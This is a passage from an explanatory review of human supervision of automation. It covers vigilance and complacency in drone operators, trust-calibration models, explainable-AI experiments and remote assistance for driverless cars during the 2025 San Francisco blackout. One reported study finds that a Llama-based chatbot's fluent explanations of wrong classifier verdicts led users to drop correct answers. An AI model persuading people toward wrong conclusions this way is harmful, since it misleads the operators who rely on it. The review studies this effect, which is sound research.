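In another condition of the experiments, monitoring was the only task, and people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. This is a problem for the 2008 proposal because it suggests that complacency mainly affects people who have other work to do. Saget and colleagues themselves say that complacency is more likely when the operator has many tasks. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) likewise notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. The danger would then be greatest during an intrusion, when, under the proposal, the operator answers with a quick yes or no.

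A half-hour session is weak evidence of how an operator will perform over a night shift, however. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, several studies have found that people can't sustain attention efficiently for hours. An operator might check the system carefully for the first half-hour of a patrol but poorly by the fourth hour, even with nothing else to do.

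The evidence for skill decay is less direct. Saget and colleagues rely on general research showing that people forget skills they don't practise, and add that a failure does more harm when the operator has left more to the automation. Cooke and Myers found that a long break hurt the performance of simulated drone teams only temporarily. The kind of practice also matters, since answering "Which building?" gives the operator practice in wording orders, but little in spotting neglected ground or recognising false alarms.

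### Four hours with little to do

Drone operators spend most of their shifts watching and waiting, and MIT News reported in 2012 that a shift can last up to 12 hours. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, quotes a Predator pilot who described the job as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake". The paper also describes an airliner that flew 150 miles past Minneapolis in 2009, and lists automation among the reasons for the crew's low vigilance.

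*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) describes four-hour simulated missions in which the system needed the operator's input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time and became less able to keep their attention on the mission as the hours passed, though their reaction times generally got shorter.

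Distraction did not always lead to poor results. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the mission. The second-best checked back regularly, just often enough to help the automation when needed, and scored only 1% lower than the best. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently. Operators may therefore not need to be constantly involved, as long as something brings them back in time.

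Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to encourage this switching with sound. Nine students each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. In one session, they heard doorbell-like chimes that became more and less frequent in a regular cycle. Average scores were lower with the chimes, but the chimes had no significant effect on scores or attention. Some participants found them confusing, because they were already working and couldn't see why they were being prompted to pay attention.

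The students may not have needed the chimes, since they were distracted only 12% of the time. The most distracted student did seem to follow the chimes, and scored above the group's average with them and below it without them. But this student's own score was lower in the session with the chimes, which was also their first, so this is weak evidence that the chimes helped.

How the students used their free time may be more useful to a designer. The mission required work for only about five minutes, or 2.1% of the session. The students were busy for about 35 minutes, or 14.6%, mostly because they gave themselves extra work, such as changing the areas the vehicles searched.

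*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) contrasts two competing explanations for why vigilance fades. Peter Hancock blames the displays used in typical laboratory experiments, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Joel Warm and colleagues hold that even a well-designed display can't solve the problem, because automation turns an active controller into a monitor. The students' behaviour fits Hancock's emphasis on control, since they were free to change the search and did. But they were unusually resistant to boredom, according to a questionnaire, so other operators might not have done the same.

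### Whether attention shrinks when demand is low

Another explanation for poor performance after a quiet period, proposed by Mark Young and Neville Stanton, is that a person's mental capacity shrinks when a task demands little. On this theory, a sudden demand can overload an operator who would have coped if they had already been fairly busy. Most theories of workload instead treat capacity as fixed, which implies that an idle operator has plenty to spare.

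In the earlier example, three alarms bring 120 seconds of mission work in 150 seconds, a time-pressure ratio of 0.8. If a long quiet period reduces the operator's working speed by a quarter, the same work takes 160 seconds and the ratio rises to 1.07. An estimate based on events would miss this difference because the system would record the same alarms in both cases.

Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, reported early results from a driving simulator. Automation lowered drivers' workload, but when it failed, a significant proportion of them couldn't effectively take back control. This fits the theory, but also the simpler explanation that the drivers hadn't been following what was happening on the road.

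If capacity shrinks through lack of use, as Young and Stanton argue, any mental effort might help to maintain it, including rephrasing an order. If the problem is lost awareness, the effort has to involve the mission. The case for Saget and colleagues' proposal is therefore stronger if Young and Stanton are right, although Saget and colleagues argue mainly from awareness.

### What harder dialogue can and can't do

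A question about an order directs the operator's attention to whatever they need to think about to answer it. "Which building?" may send them back to the map, where they might notice a neglected corner of the base, while "Please rephrase" directs their attention to the wording. Asking for a rephrasing is therefore a poor way to keep the operator aware of the situation, even when little is happening, although it demands the most effort.

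A more basic difficulty is that the system can ask for clarification only when the operator gives an order, and in SMAART the quietest level of patrol is by definition one without commands. Suppose an operator gives one ambiguous order every ten minutes for four hours, 24 in total. With the earlier invented figures, asking "Which building?" takes 2.6 seconds longer on average than proposing a meaning, so always asking would add about one minute of dialogue over the four hours. Seven times as many orders would add only about seven minutes.

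Harder dialogue might even reduce involvement. The students in Mkrtchyan and colleagues' study kept themselves busy by giving orders they didn't have to give. If each of those orders had led to a round of questions, the students might have given fewer.

Operators may also resent a system that is unhelpful on purpose. One user of the chat that Robb and colleagues tested found rephrasing hard, even though that chat wasn't withholding help. An operator who discovers that the software understood "the tower" all along has good reason to be annoyed, and that annoyance would not help the feeling of teamwork.

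Deliberate unhelpfulness also conflicts with the fourth benefit, learning what the other side can do. If the system always asks about "the tower" during quiet patrols, the operator may conclude that it can't interpret the name and waste time on a longer description during an intrusion. To stay predictable, the system would have to make clear that it is asking the question for practice. For example, it could offer its guess if the operator doesn't answer within a few seconds.

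The common language is the easiest of the four benefits to defend, but the pairs in the tangram experiment settled on short names in only six rounds. Once the operator knows the names of the main buildings, further questions about them add little.

### Giving the operator real decisions

To keep the operator's mind on the mission, the system could give them more mission tasks. Heard and colleagues tried this with SAHRTA, which handed automated tasks (in practice, the joystick tracking task) back to the operator during underload.

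This barely changed the estimated load. The average during underload was 9.8 without adaptation and 10.6 with it, on a scale up to 62, and both groups varied by more than 5 points around their averages. Participants' own ratings didn't differ significantly either. Heard and colleagues explain that the system could give back only the tracking task. It couldn't make up radio calls or set off alarms, because these represented real events. A drone interface likewise can't produce intruders to keep the operator busy.

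In the quiet periods, participants without adaptation corrected 69% of the light and gauge faults, while those whose version of SAHRTA only automated tasks and gave them back corrected every fault. Getting a task back may have kept these participants alert, but there were only four of them, and the software may still have been handling some of the faults at the start of each quiet period. Participants whose version changed only the alerts and the way they used the radio corrected 92% without getting any task back.

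In a more recent experiment, people made decisions instead of using a joystick. For *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) had 33 people watch videos of a ground vehicle carrying supplies. The camera view from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle appeared in a corner of the screen. Each person supervised one mission of about ten minutes in autonomous mode and another in assisted mode. In autonomous mode, the vehicle paused at possible obstacles and then drove on, and the participant couldn't intervene. In assisted mode, it stopped and prompted the participant to either let it continue or take over.

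| Average rating | Autonomous | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility (1 to 7) | 2.94 | 3.85 |
| Mental demand (20-point scale) | 6.46 | 6.27 |
| Confidence in the decisions (1 to 7) | 6.11 | 6.19 |
| Perceived reliability of the system (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 4.66 |

The assisted mode made people feel significantly more responsible without raising mental demand, so involving them doesn't have to tire them. It also made the system seem significantly less reliable, although the vehicle drove the same way.

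People who can't intervene have little to feel responsible for, and even in the assisted mode the average rating was just below the middle of the scale. The thesis recommends assisted autonomy for situation awareness, but participants answered the awareness questions only once, after both missions, so their answers can't show which mode was better. With ten clips in ten minutes, the missions were also much busier than a night patrol.

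The decisions also led to unnecessary takeovers. In some clips, the drone's earlier picture showed a blocked road while the ground vehicle's current view showed a clear one. Participants chose to take over in 31.8% of these cases, compared with 7.6% when both views showed a clear road. The road was clear every time, so taking over would only have delayed a real vehicle. Such delays are easier to accept on a quiet patrol than during an intrusion, which is a reason to offer these decisions when little is happening.

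Andersson and Othman changed who made a mission decision, but not how hard it was to express. Their result therefore supports giving the operator a larger share of mission control, but provides little evidence about making dialogue harder. In SMAART, the system could ask the operator to choose which zone the drones should visit more often. A poor choice would probably do little harm, since the naval cadets who tested SMAART made the patrol only slightly better or worse than it was with the drones alone.

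Requests for approval are simpler to build, but operators can start saying yes out of routine, which Saget and colleagues want to avoid. The take-over requests, though, gave participants two views to compare before they answered. Asking for a prediction would demand more thought. After a false alarm at the north fence, for example, the system could ask which hangar an intruder there would reach first. The operator would have to study the map and think ahead, which is the third level of situation awareness, and the system could check the answer. Too many such questions would feel like an exam, and a wrong answer might only mean that the operator had information the software lacked.

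Rotating operators every hour or two doesn't depend on the interface and would avoid the worst effects of a 12-hour shift, but it wouldn't prevent the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured after 20 minutes. Each replacement also has to learn where the drones are, what has happened and which names are in use. New members hurt performance for a while in the teams Cooke and Myers studied, so a quiet period is the best time for a handover, with enough time for both operators to go over the map together.

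### From quiet to crisis

A quiet period can be hardest on the operator when it ends. Hooey and colleagues note that a change between underload and overload can itself cause a temporary spike in workload, on top of the new work.

Even a short delay can matter. In the three-alarm example, the operator has just over 8 seconds to spare with a system that proposes meanings. If the operator needs 30 seconds to put down a book, find the drones on the map and work out which ones are free, they are more than 20 seconds behind before giving the first order.

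Heard and colleagues included sudden changes of this kind in their experiment. They changed the load every seven and a half minutes, once straight from underload to overload. But they averaged the results for each load level across the whole session, so the figures don't show whether people did worse just after the jump. Seven and a half minutes is also too short for the kind of boredom that Mastracchio and colleagues studied.

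The 2008 rule could make the switch from patrol to alarm harder, because the form of dialogue would change at the same time as the mission. An operator who has spent the patrol answering open questions would suddenly get proposals to confirm. The interface could reduce the disruption by keeping the same names and screen layout and changing only who does the clarifying. It could also begin with one short message giving the alarm's location and the available drones, so that an operator who has been reading doesn't have to work these out from the map.

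To test whether harder dialogue prepares operators for a sudden jump in workload, researchers would need to compare it with an equal amount of mission work. During a patrol lasting several hours, one group could answer questions about its orders, a second could spend the same amount of time choosing where the drones should search, and a third could do neither. The most useful measurement would be how long each group took to send the right drones in response to the first alarm.

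## How the dialogue affects trust and reliance

Participants in Andersson and Othman's experiment rated the vehicle as less reliable when it stopped to ask them for decisions, although it drove the same way. How a system communicates can therefore change an operator's opinion of it, and perhaps how much work the operator leaves to it. Saget and colleagues argued that managing the dialogue well could increase the operator's trust, and that more trust should improve performance.

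### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the individual is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is something the operator does, such as letting a drone plan its own route.

People tend to rely on automation they trust, but workload can also affect whether they use it. A busy operator may not have time to switch on a route planner they trust, or may use one they distrust because handling three alarms leaves no time to plan by hand.

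Calibration is how closely trust matches what the automation can do. An operator who overtrusts the automation expects too much of it, and one who distrusts it expects too little. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't step in when the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

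Distrust also takes up the operator's time. In experiments for the doctoral dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it.

Trust can also be more or less specific. An operator may rightly trust the drones to patrol but not to recognise a false alarm. With dialogue, trusting a drone to reach building B213 is also different from trusting the interface to understand which building the operator meant. A single rating of trust in "the system" combines these different kinds of trust.

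### Lee and Moray's equations

Saget and colleagues start from a model by John Lee and Neville Moray. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe the experiment behind it. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, and after each trial they rated their trust from 1 to 10. In Saget and colleagues' notation, the trust equation is:

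Trust(t) = α₁ Trust(t−1) − α₂ Fault(t) + α₃ Fault(t−1) + α₄ Perf(t) − α₅ Perf(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one. Perf is the joint performance of operator and machine, as a percentage of the best possible. Fault is 0 if there was no fault, and otherwise a code from 1 to 4 for how far the machine deviated from the operator's setting.

*Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that Lee and Moray reviewed, gives the original equation with its fitted values. The terms and signs match Saget and colleagues' version. In order, the coefficients are 0.570, 0.740, 0.296, 0.062 and 0.013. The term for the previous fault is positive because the previous trust rating already includes the loss of trust that fault caused, and this term reverses part of that loss.

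The second equation predicts how much work the operator gives to the automation:

Share(t) = φ Share(t−1) + β₁ (Trust(t) − Self-confidence(t)) + β₂ Bias + noise

Self-confidence is the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand, and bias is a personal leaning for or against automation. An operator who trusts the automation may still take over if they trust themselves more.

The example below uses the fitted coefficients for trust. The values for the second equation are invented: φ is 0.6, β₁ is 4, the bias term adds 20 points, self-confidence stays at 6 and there is no noise. Trust and performance are steady until a large fault occurs in trial 1.

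| Trial | Fault | Performance | Trust | Share given to automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80 | 9.1 | 81% |
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 4.9 | 64% |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 8.2 | 67% |
| 3 | 0 | 80 | 8.6 | 71% |

In trial 1, for instance, trust is 0.57 × 9.1 − 0.74 × 4 + 0.062 × 60 − 0.013 × 80, or about 4.9. Trust regains about three quarters of the loss in the next trial, and the rest returns slowly. The share of work recovers much more slowly, regaining less than half of the loss by trial 3. The original trials lasted about six minutes, so an operator who took work back after a fault might still be doing much of it twelve minutes later, when the next alarm arrives.

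Saget and colleagues' version of the second equation leaves out φ, so the whole previous share carries over to the next trial. With the numbers in the example, the share would grow by about 32 percentage points on every trial before the fault and soon pass 100%. The original equation avoids this as long as φ is below 1.

In Lee's dissertation, the model fitted its own data well, with trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounting for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research that also found that people's choice to use automation depended on trust and self-confidence together, not on the automation's accuracy or the task's difficulty. In *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, Williams later used data from 340 participants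 to fit a model that links trust and self-confidence.

The trust equation's fitted numbers don't transfer easily to drones. With perfect performance and no faults, the equation settles at 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. The faults in the experiment went no higher than about 35%, so the equation can't be relied on to predict trust in a complete failure.

Experience may also affect trust for longer than one trial. Consistent with the equation, research summarised in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that trust rises after successes and falls after failures. But in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues found that trust fell even as reliability rose if reliability started at 50%, though it grew if reliability started at 70%. Operators may therefore not regain trust in an interface that misinterprets half of their first orders just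 because it improves.

### Adding the dialogue to the model

Saget and colleagues object that these equations leave out the quality of the dialogue. They propose two additions: how well the operator and the system have understood each other, and whether the system's way of communicating suits the situation and the operator's workload. They give no equation, measure or estimate for either. One way to write their idea would be:

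Trust(t) = Lee and Moray's terms + γ₁ Understanding(t) + γ₂ Fit(t)

Understanding could be measured as the share of orders the system interpreted correctly the first time. Fit could be low when the system asks open questions during an intrusion.

These terms would be hard to separate from performance. If the system misunderstands an order and sends two drones to the wrong building, performance drops, and the original equation already accounts for the resulting loss of trust. The new terms are useful only if dialogue changes trust even when performance is the same. Andersson and Othman's result suggests that it can, although their two modes also differed in whether people could take over. A cleaner test would give two groups the same drone behaviour and mission results, but have the interface ask one group many more questions.

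An earlier model did include one property of the interface. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, assume that trust follows the operator's belief about what the automation can do, with some delay. When the operator can observe the automation, the belief changes like this:

new belief = old belief + b × (true capability − old belief)

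The value b is the interface's transparency, or how well it shows what the automation can do. Suppose fog cuts a drone's chance of spotting an intruder from 90% to 50%. If b is 0.5, the operator's estimate of that chance falls to 70% after one update and 60% after two. If b is 0.1, the estimate is still about 82% after two updates, so the operator overtrusts the drone for longer.

Operators can learn what some automation is able to do only while they are using it. In the model, an operator who has taken over a task from such automation stops learning about it, and the operator's belief about its abilities drifts back to what it was at the start. A short message that the fog has cleared and the drone is spotting test targets again could correct that belief.

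### What explanations change

Explaining a system's behaviour is an obvious way to make it more transparent. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues compared three styles of explanation for MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles, in *Explainable Autonomy* (2018). They divided 21 people who worked on software for such vehicles into three groups of seven. Each person watched three videos in which an operator asked, for example, why a vehicle was spiralling upwards. The answer might be that it was coming up for a GPS fix or moving to a safe depth.

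| Style of explanation | Trust | Improved understanding (1 to 7) | Worth reading (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, in detail | 76.7% | 5.31 | 5.76 |
| One reason, in detail | 68.4% | 5.00 | 5.62 |
| Several reasons, briefly | 72.0% | 5.86 | 6.24 |

Only the differences in understanding were statistically significant. Explanations that gave several brief reasons did best, perhaps because experts didn't need the detail. Giving a single reason also caused a problem when new data made another reason more likely, because the system then seemed to contradict its earlier explanation.

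The understanding scores are participants' own ratings of how much the explanations helped, rather than test results. The analysis also appears to have counted each person's ratings for the three videos separately, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment couldn't measure reliance because participants had no vehicle to supervise. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues left workload for later research, but they warn that people read explanations only if the benefit seems worth the effort. They also warn that explanations may add to cognitive load, citing 2016 work by Mercado and colleagues on managing several unmanned vehicles.

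A newer experiment by Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, did measure reliance. In it, 57 people with some experience of AI checked alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The researchers chose 20 alerts so that a classifier's verdict was right on 14 and wrong on six. Participants gave their own answer before and after using one of three interfaces. One group saw only the verdict, a second could look up explanations on a dashboard, and a third could get explanations based on the same evidence from a chatbot built on Llama 3.1.

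| Result (average) | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Dropped a wrong answer when the classifier was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the classifier was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final answers correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations made people more accurate, mostly by making them agree with the classifier more often. Anyone who accepted its every verdict would have scored 70%, about the same as the chatbot group. When participants started with the right answer and the classifier was wrong, those using the chatbot nearly always abandoned their answer.

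Trust ratings were nearly the same, at 4.23 for the chatbot and 4.20 for the dashboard, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the difference in what people did when the classifier was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people more easily accept a fluent answer without checking the evidence behind it. But their statistical tests compared all three groups at once, so the results don't establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. A newer language model might explain the evidence better, but a more fluent explanation of a wrong verdict could also be more persuasive.

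Nguyen and colleagues recommend features that make people stop and check before deciding. A choice between two highlighted buildings would do this. But checking takes effort that an operator dealing with an intrusion also needs for the mission, whereas the participants had no other mission to attend to.

### Choosing how much to explain

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tried to balance the two needs by estimating trust and workload together. Participants in their experiment searched 15 simulated buildings per mission as fast as possible. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. At its lowest level of transparency, it reported only whether gunmen were present and which armour to wear. The next level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had detected.

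The model treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either low or high. It estimates them from two things the computer can observe:

- whether the person follows the recommendation, which indicates trust
- how long the person takes to respond, which indicates workload

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with high trust follow 90% of recommendations, people with low trust follow 40%, and the system starts with an equal probability for each state. If the person follows the next recommendation, the estimated chance of high trust rises from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%. If the person rejects it instead, the estimate falls to about 14%.

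The model also includes the probability of each state changing after a good or bad recommendation at each level of transparency. Akash and colleagues fitted these probabilities to participants' behaviour, so they are the nearest thing to an estimate of Saget and colleagues' second term. The software can then choose the level of transparency that should lead to the best performance. It might explain more to a distrustful person with time to spare, and less to someone who is busy and already trusts the robot about as much as its reliability warrants.

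Akash and colleagues tested three such policies against a system that didn't adapt, and concluded that adjusting transparency this way can optimise the team's performance. This supports adapting the dialogue, but only for a person making one decision at a time. It also improves on the 2008 rule in one respect, because a rule based only on workload would always give a busy operator less to read, even one who was about to accept a bad recommendation.

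The model's weak point is its assumption that trust affects only whether people follow advice and that workload affects only how fast they respond. A hurried operator may accept advice because there is no time to check it, and the model would count that as trust. An operator who takes time to compare the advice with the map would look overloaded. Both happen often in supervision, so the software could withhold an explanation from the person who most needs it.

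### When more trust helps

The armour task also shows why more trust doesn't always improve performance. Searching a building takes about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but a person in light armour who meets gunmen loses another 20 seconds. If the robot says a building is safe and is wrong with probability p, then:

average time in light armour = 3 + 20 × p

Raising a person's trust in the robot saves time only if fewer than 20% of its all-clears are wrong. If 10% are wrong, a person who follows them and wears light armour takes 5 seconds on average, while someone who distrusts the robot and wears heavy armour takes 7. If 30% are wrong, following them takes 9 seconds on average, so more trust would slow people down.

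The value of high trust depends on how often the assistant is right. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* reports an average trust rating of 4.64 for its AI assistant and calls high trust critical for such work, but the rating alone is not a sign of success. Saget and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators could calibrate their trust if the system told them about its rare errors. An interface that flags uncertainty about an order might briefly lower trust but improve the result.

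A heavier workload can make people rely less on automation, even though it leaves them less time to do the work themselves. In one experiment, 101 students each supervised four simulated drones for an hour, with advice that was right 80% of the time. Some had six tasks a minute and others fourteen. The busier students followed the advice less often when deciding whether to authorise a weapon, a moderately large difference (0.62 standard deviations). The extra load made almost no difference to how often they followed it when counting symbols in images.

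The busier students would have been slightly more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. Their answers on the two tasks were 77.1% correct on average, compared with 80.9% for the less busy group. They also left about twice as many items unopened as that group did. The researchers suggest that overload may have reduced trust, or that people cope with overload by relying on themselves. However, the experiment did not measure how much the students trusted the advice.

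These students and the people who gave up right answers after talking to a chatbot show that designers can't assume a busy operator will always rely on the system too much, or always too little. To correct either error, the system needs a record of how often its advice has been right on that particular task and how often the operator has followed wrong advice.

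## Remote assistance for driverless cars

A driverless car sometimes comes to a scene that its software can't interpret with confidence, such as a lane closed with unusual signs. It can then send a question to an operator in a distant control centre. The question is usually about the road rather than an ambiguous order, but the choice is the same as before. The car can work out the answer itself or take up the time of an operator who has other cars to help.

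### Advice versus remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person only supplies information or advice while the car keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving that person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) quotes the industry's standard definition, which calls remote assistance "event-driven", meaning it starts when the car meets a situation it can't manage.

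Seven US companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can only offer advice, and that a truck pulls over safely if nobody answers. In a typical request described by Motional, the car stops and sends the remote assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The car checks its surroundings again before moving, and stays stopped if something is in the way.

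Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but told Senator Ed Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

A delayed signal matters more in remote driving than in remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Waymo's median one-way lag is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. When a stationary car needs advice, a quarter of a second matters much less than the wait for a free assistant.

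All seven companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### How many assistants, and how many questions

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each. The cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles of driving each hour per assistant on duty. Each assistant answers a request, usually within seconds, then returns to a shared pool rather than watching particular cars.

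The fleet has since grown. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put it at 4,488 cars in November. At February's ratio of cars to assistants, a fleet that size would need about 105 assistants, although Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling as its software improves.

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its cars request help, so the frequency is unknown. Waymo wrote that the car itself resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers. Many requests therefore turn out to be unnecessary, and a raw count of them would be a poor measure of workload.

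Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. If the remaining requests are harder and take longer to handle, staffing can't fall as fast as the number of requests.

### A queue for 1,000 cars

An invented example shows how a team can go from comfortable to overwhelmed. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and a reply takes 30 seconds:

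assistants busy on average = 1,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 8.3

Nine assistants could just keep up with the requests, but some cars would have to wait because requests arrive unevenly. If arrivals and reply times both vary randomly, the average wait is about 34 seconds with nine assistants and less than 2 seconds with twelve. The twelve are busy 69% of the time, and each serves about 83 cars, compared with the 121 calculated with the fan-out formula, which leaves out waiting time.

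If every car requested help four times as often, 4,000 requests would arrive each hour. The twelve assistants can answer 12 × 120 = 1,440 an hour, so the backlog would initially grow by 2,560 an hour, or about 43 a minute.

The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another request. If every car stops while it waits, the backlog levels off when 360 cars are driving and 640 are stuck. On average, each car drives for 15 minutes and then waits for 27. Half of this backlog builds up in the first ten minutes, so a manager who takes half an hour to react faces hundreds of stationary cars.

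The example assumes that a stuck car doesn't affect the others. On a real street, it can block the cars behind it, which may then also send the operator questions.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes they send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that they should go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but their requests came in a spike, and the resulting backlog delayed replies and added to the congestion.

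Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic lights were dark by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above their usual level. Sunset was just before 5 p.m., so nightfall may have made the intersections harder to judge, but Waymo doesn't give this as a reason. The company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

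Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) report the same explanation, but both attribute it to Waymo. City records are a better check on the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher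 spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Ending new rides therefore didn't clear the streets quickly. The city cautions that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

The records also differ on how many stranded cars first responders moved. Waymo knew of two, while the city documented at least four. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars in at least 63 cases. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed both its replies to cars and its hotline.

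The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, objected that the company had left out the number of requests, the response times and the number of cars that stalled while waiting for an answer. Without those figures, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how far the assistants fell behind. Still, service was normal for hours and then declined rapidly, which is consistent with an overloaded queue.

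### When a cautious rule fails

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and says they worked in smaller outages. Asking is sensible for a single car at a traffic light that is out, because answering takes an assistant a few seconds and may prevent a crash. The checks work badly when hundreds of cars face the same problem, because each question delays the cars behind it in the queue. Most of the algorithms described earlier for deciding when to ask have the same weakness, because they assign a fixed penalty to each question regardless of how many others are waiting.

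Answering requests in order can also waste effort. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If ten cars are waiting in a line, answering the tenth car's request doesn't help until the first car moves.

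Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in cars' questions about dark traffic lights, and can now mark a whole region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain, who said that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. This is close to applying the 2008 proposal to a fleet, with the cars handling more situations without help when operators are busiest.

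However, cars then get fewer human checks in unusual conditions. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where it would be wrong for a car to treat the intersection as a four-way stop. Rivers reports that Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November 2026 after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall may be unrelated to the new rule for blackouts, but a person's judgement could help in situations like these.

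### Watching cars and answering them

Event-driven assistance depends on the car detecting that it needs help. The car can ask for help when it recognizes that it doesn't understand a scene. If it misreads the scene with full confidence, it sends no request, though a person watching the car might notice the mistake.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) measured how many cars one person can watch. Earlier estimates ranged from two to twelve, partly because experiments had combined monitoring with helping the cars, which can take very different amounts of time. In this experiment, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated cars in a suburban setting modelled on Coventry, England. They only had to identify cars that might need manual help and pass them to a separate remote operator.

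Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant drop in performance. With only three cars, they tended to micromanage, handing over cars that didn't need help and so making needless work for someone else. This is some evidence that too little work can harm supervision, even without hours of boredom.

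Constant monitoring requires many more people, though. At seven cars per person, a fleet of 1,000 would need 143 monitors, compared with twelve assistants in the queue example. Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed about 430 monitors, six times the number of assistants it had on duty. Constant monitoring is easier to justify for a small fleet, or for the few cars near a fire.

Schrank and colleagues studied the work of answering requests. Their 34 participants were engineers aged 23 to 31, with the kind of qualification that German law requires for this job. Each sat at a workstation with seven screens and resolved three kinds of request:

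- a car had stopped because of buildings reflected in a puddle, and the participant had to clear it to continue
- a parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant had to mark a path around it
- a road was closed, and the participant had to choose another route

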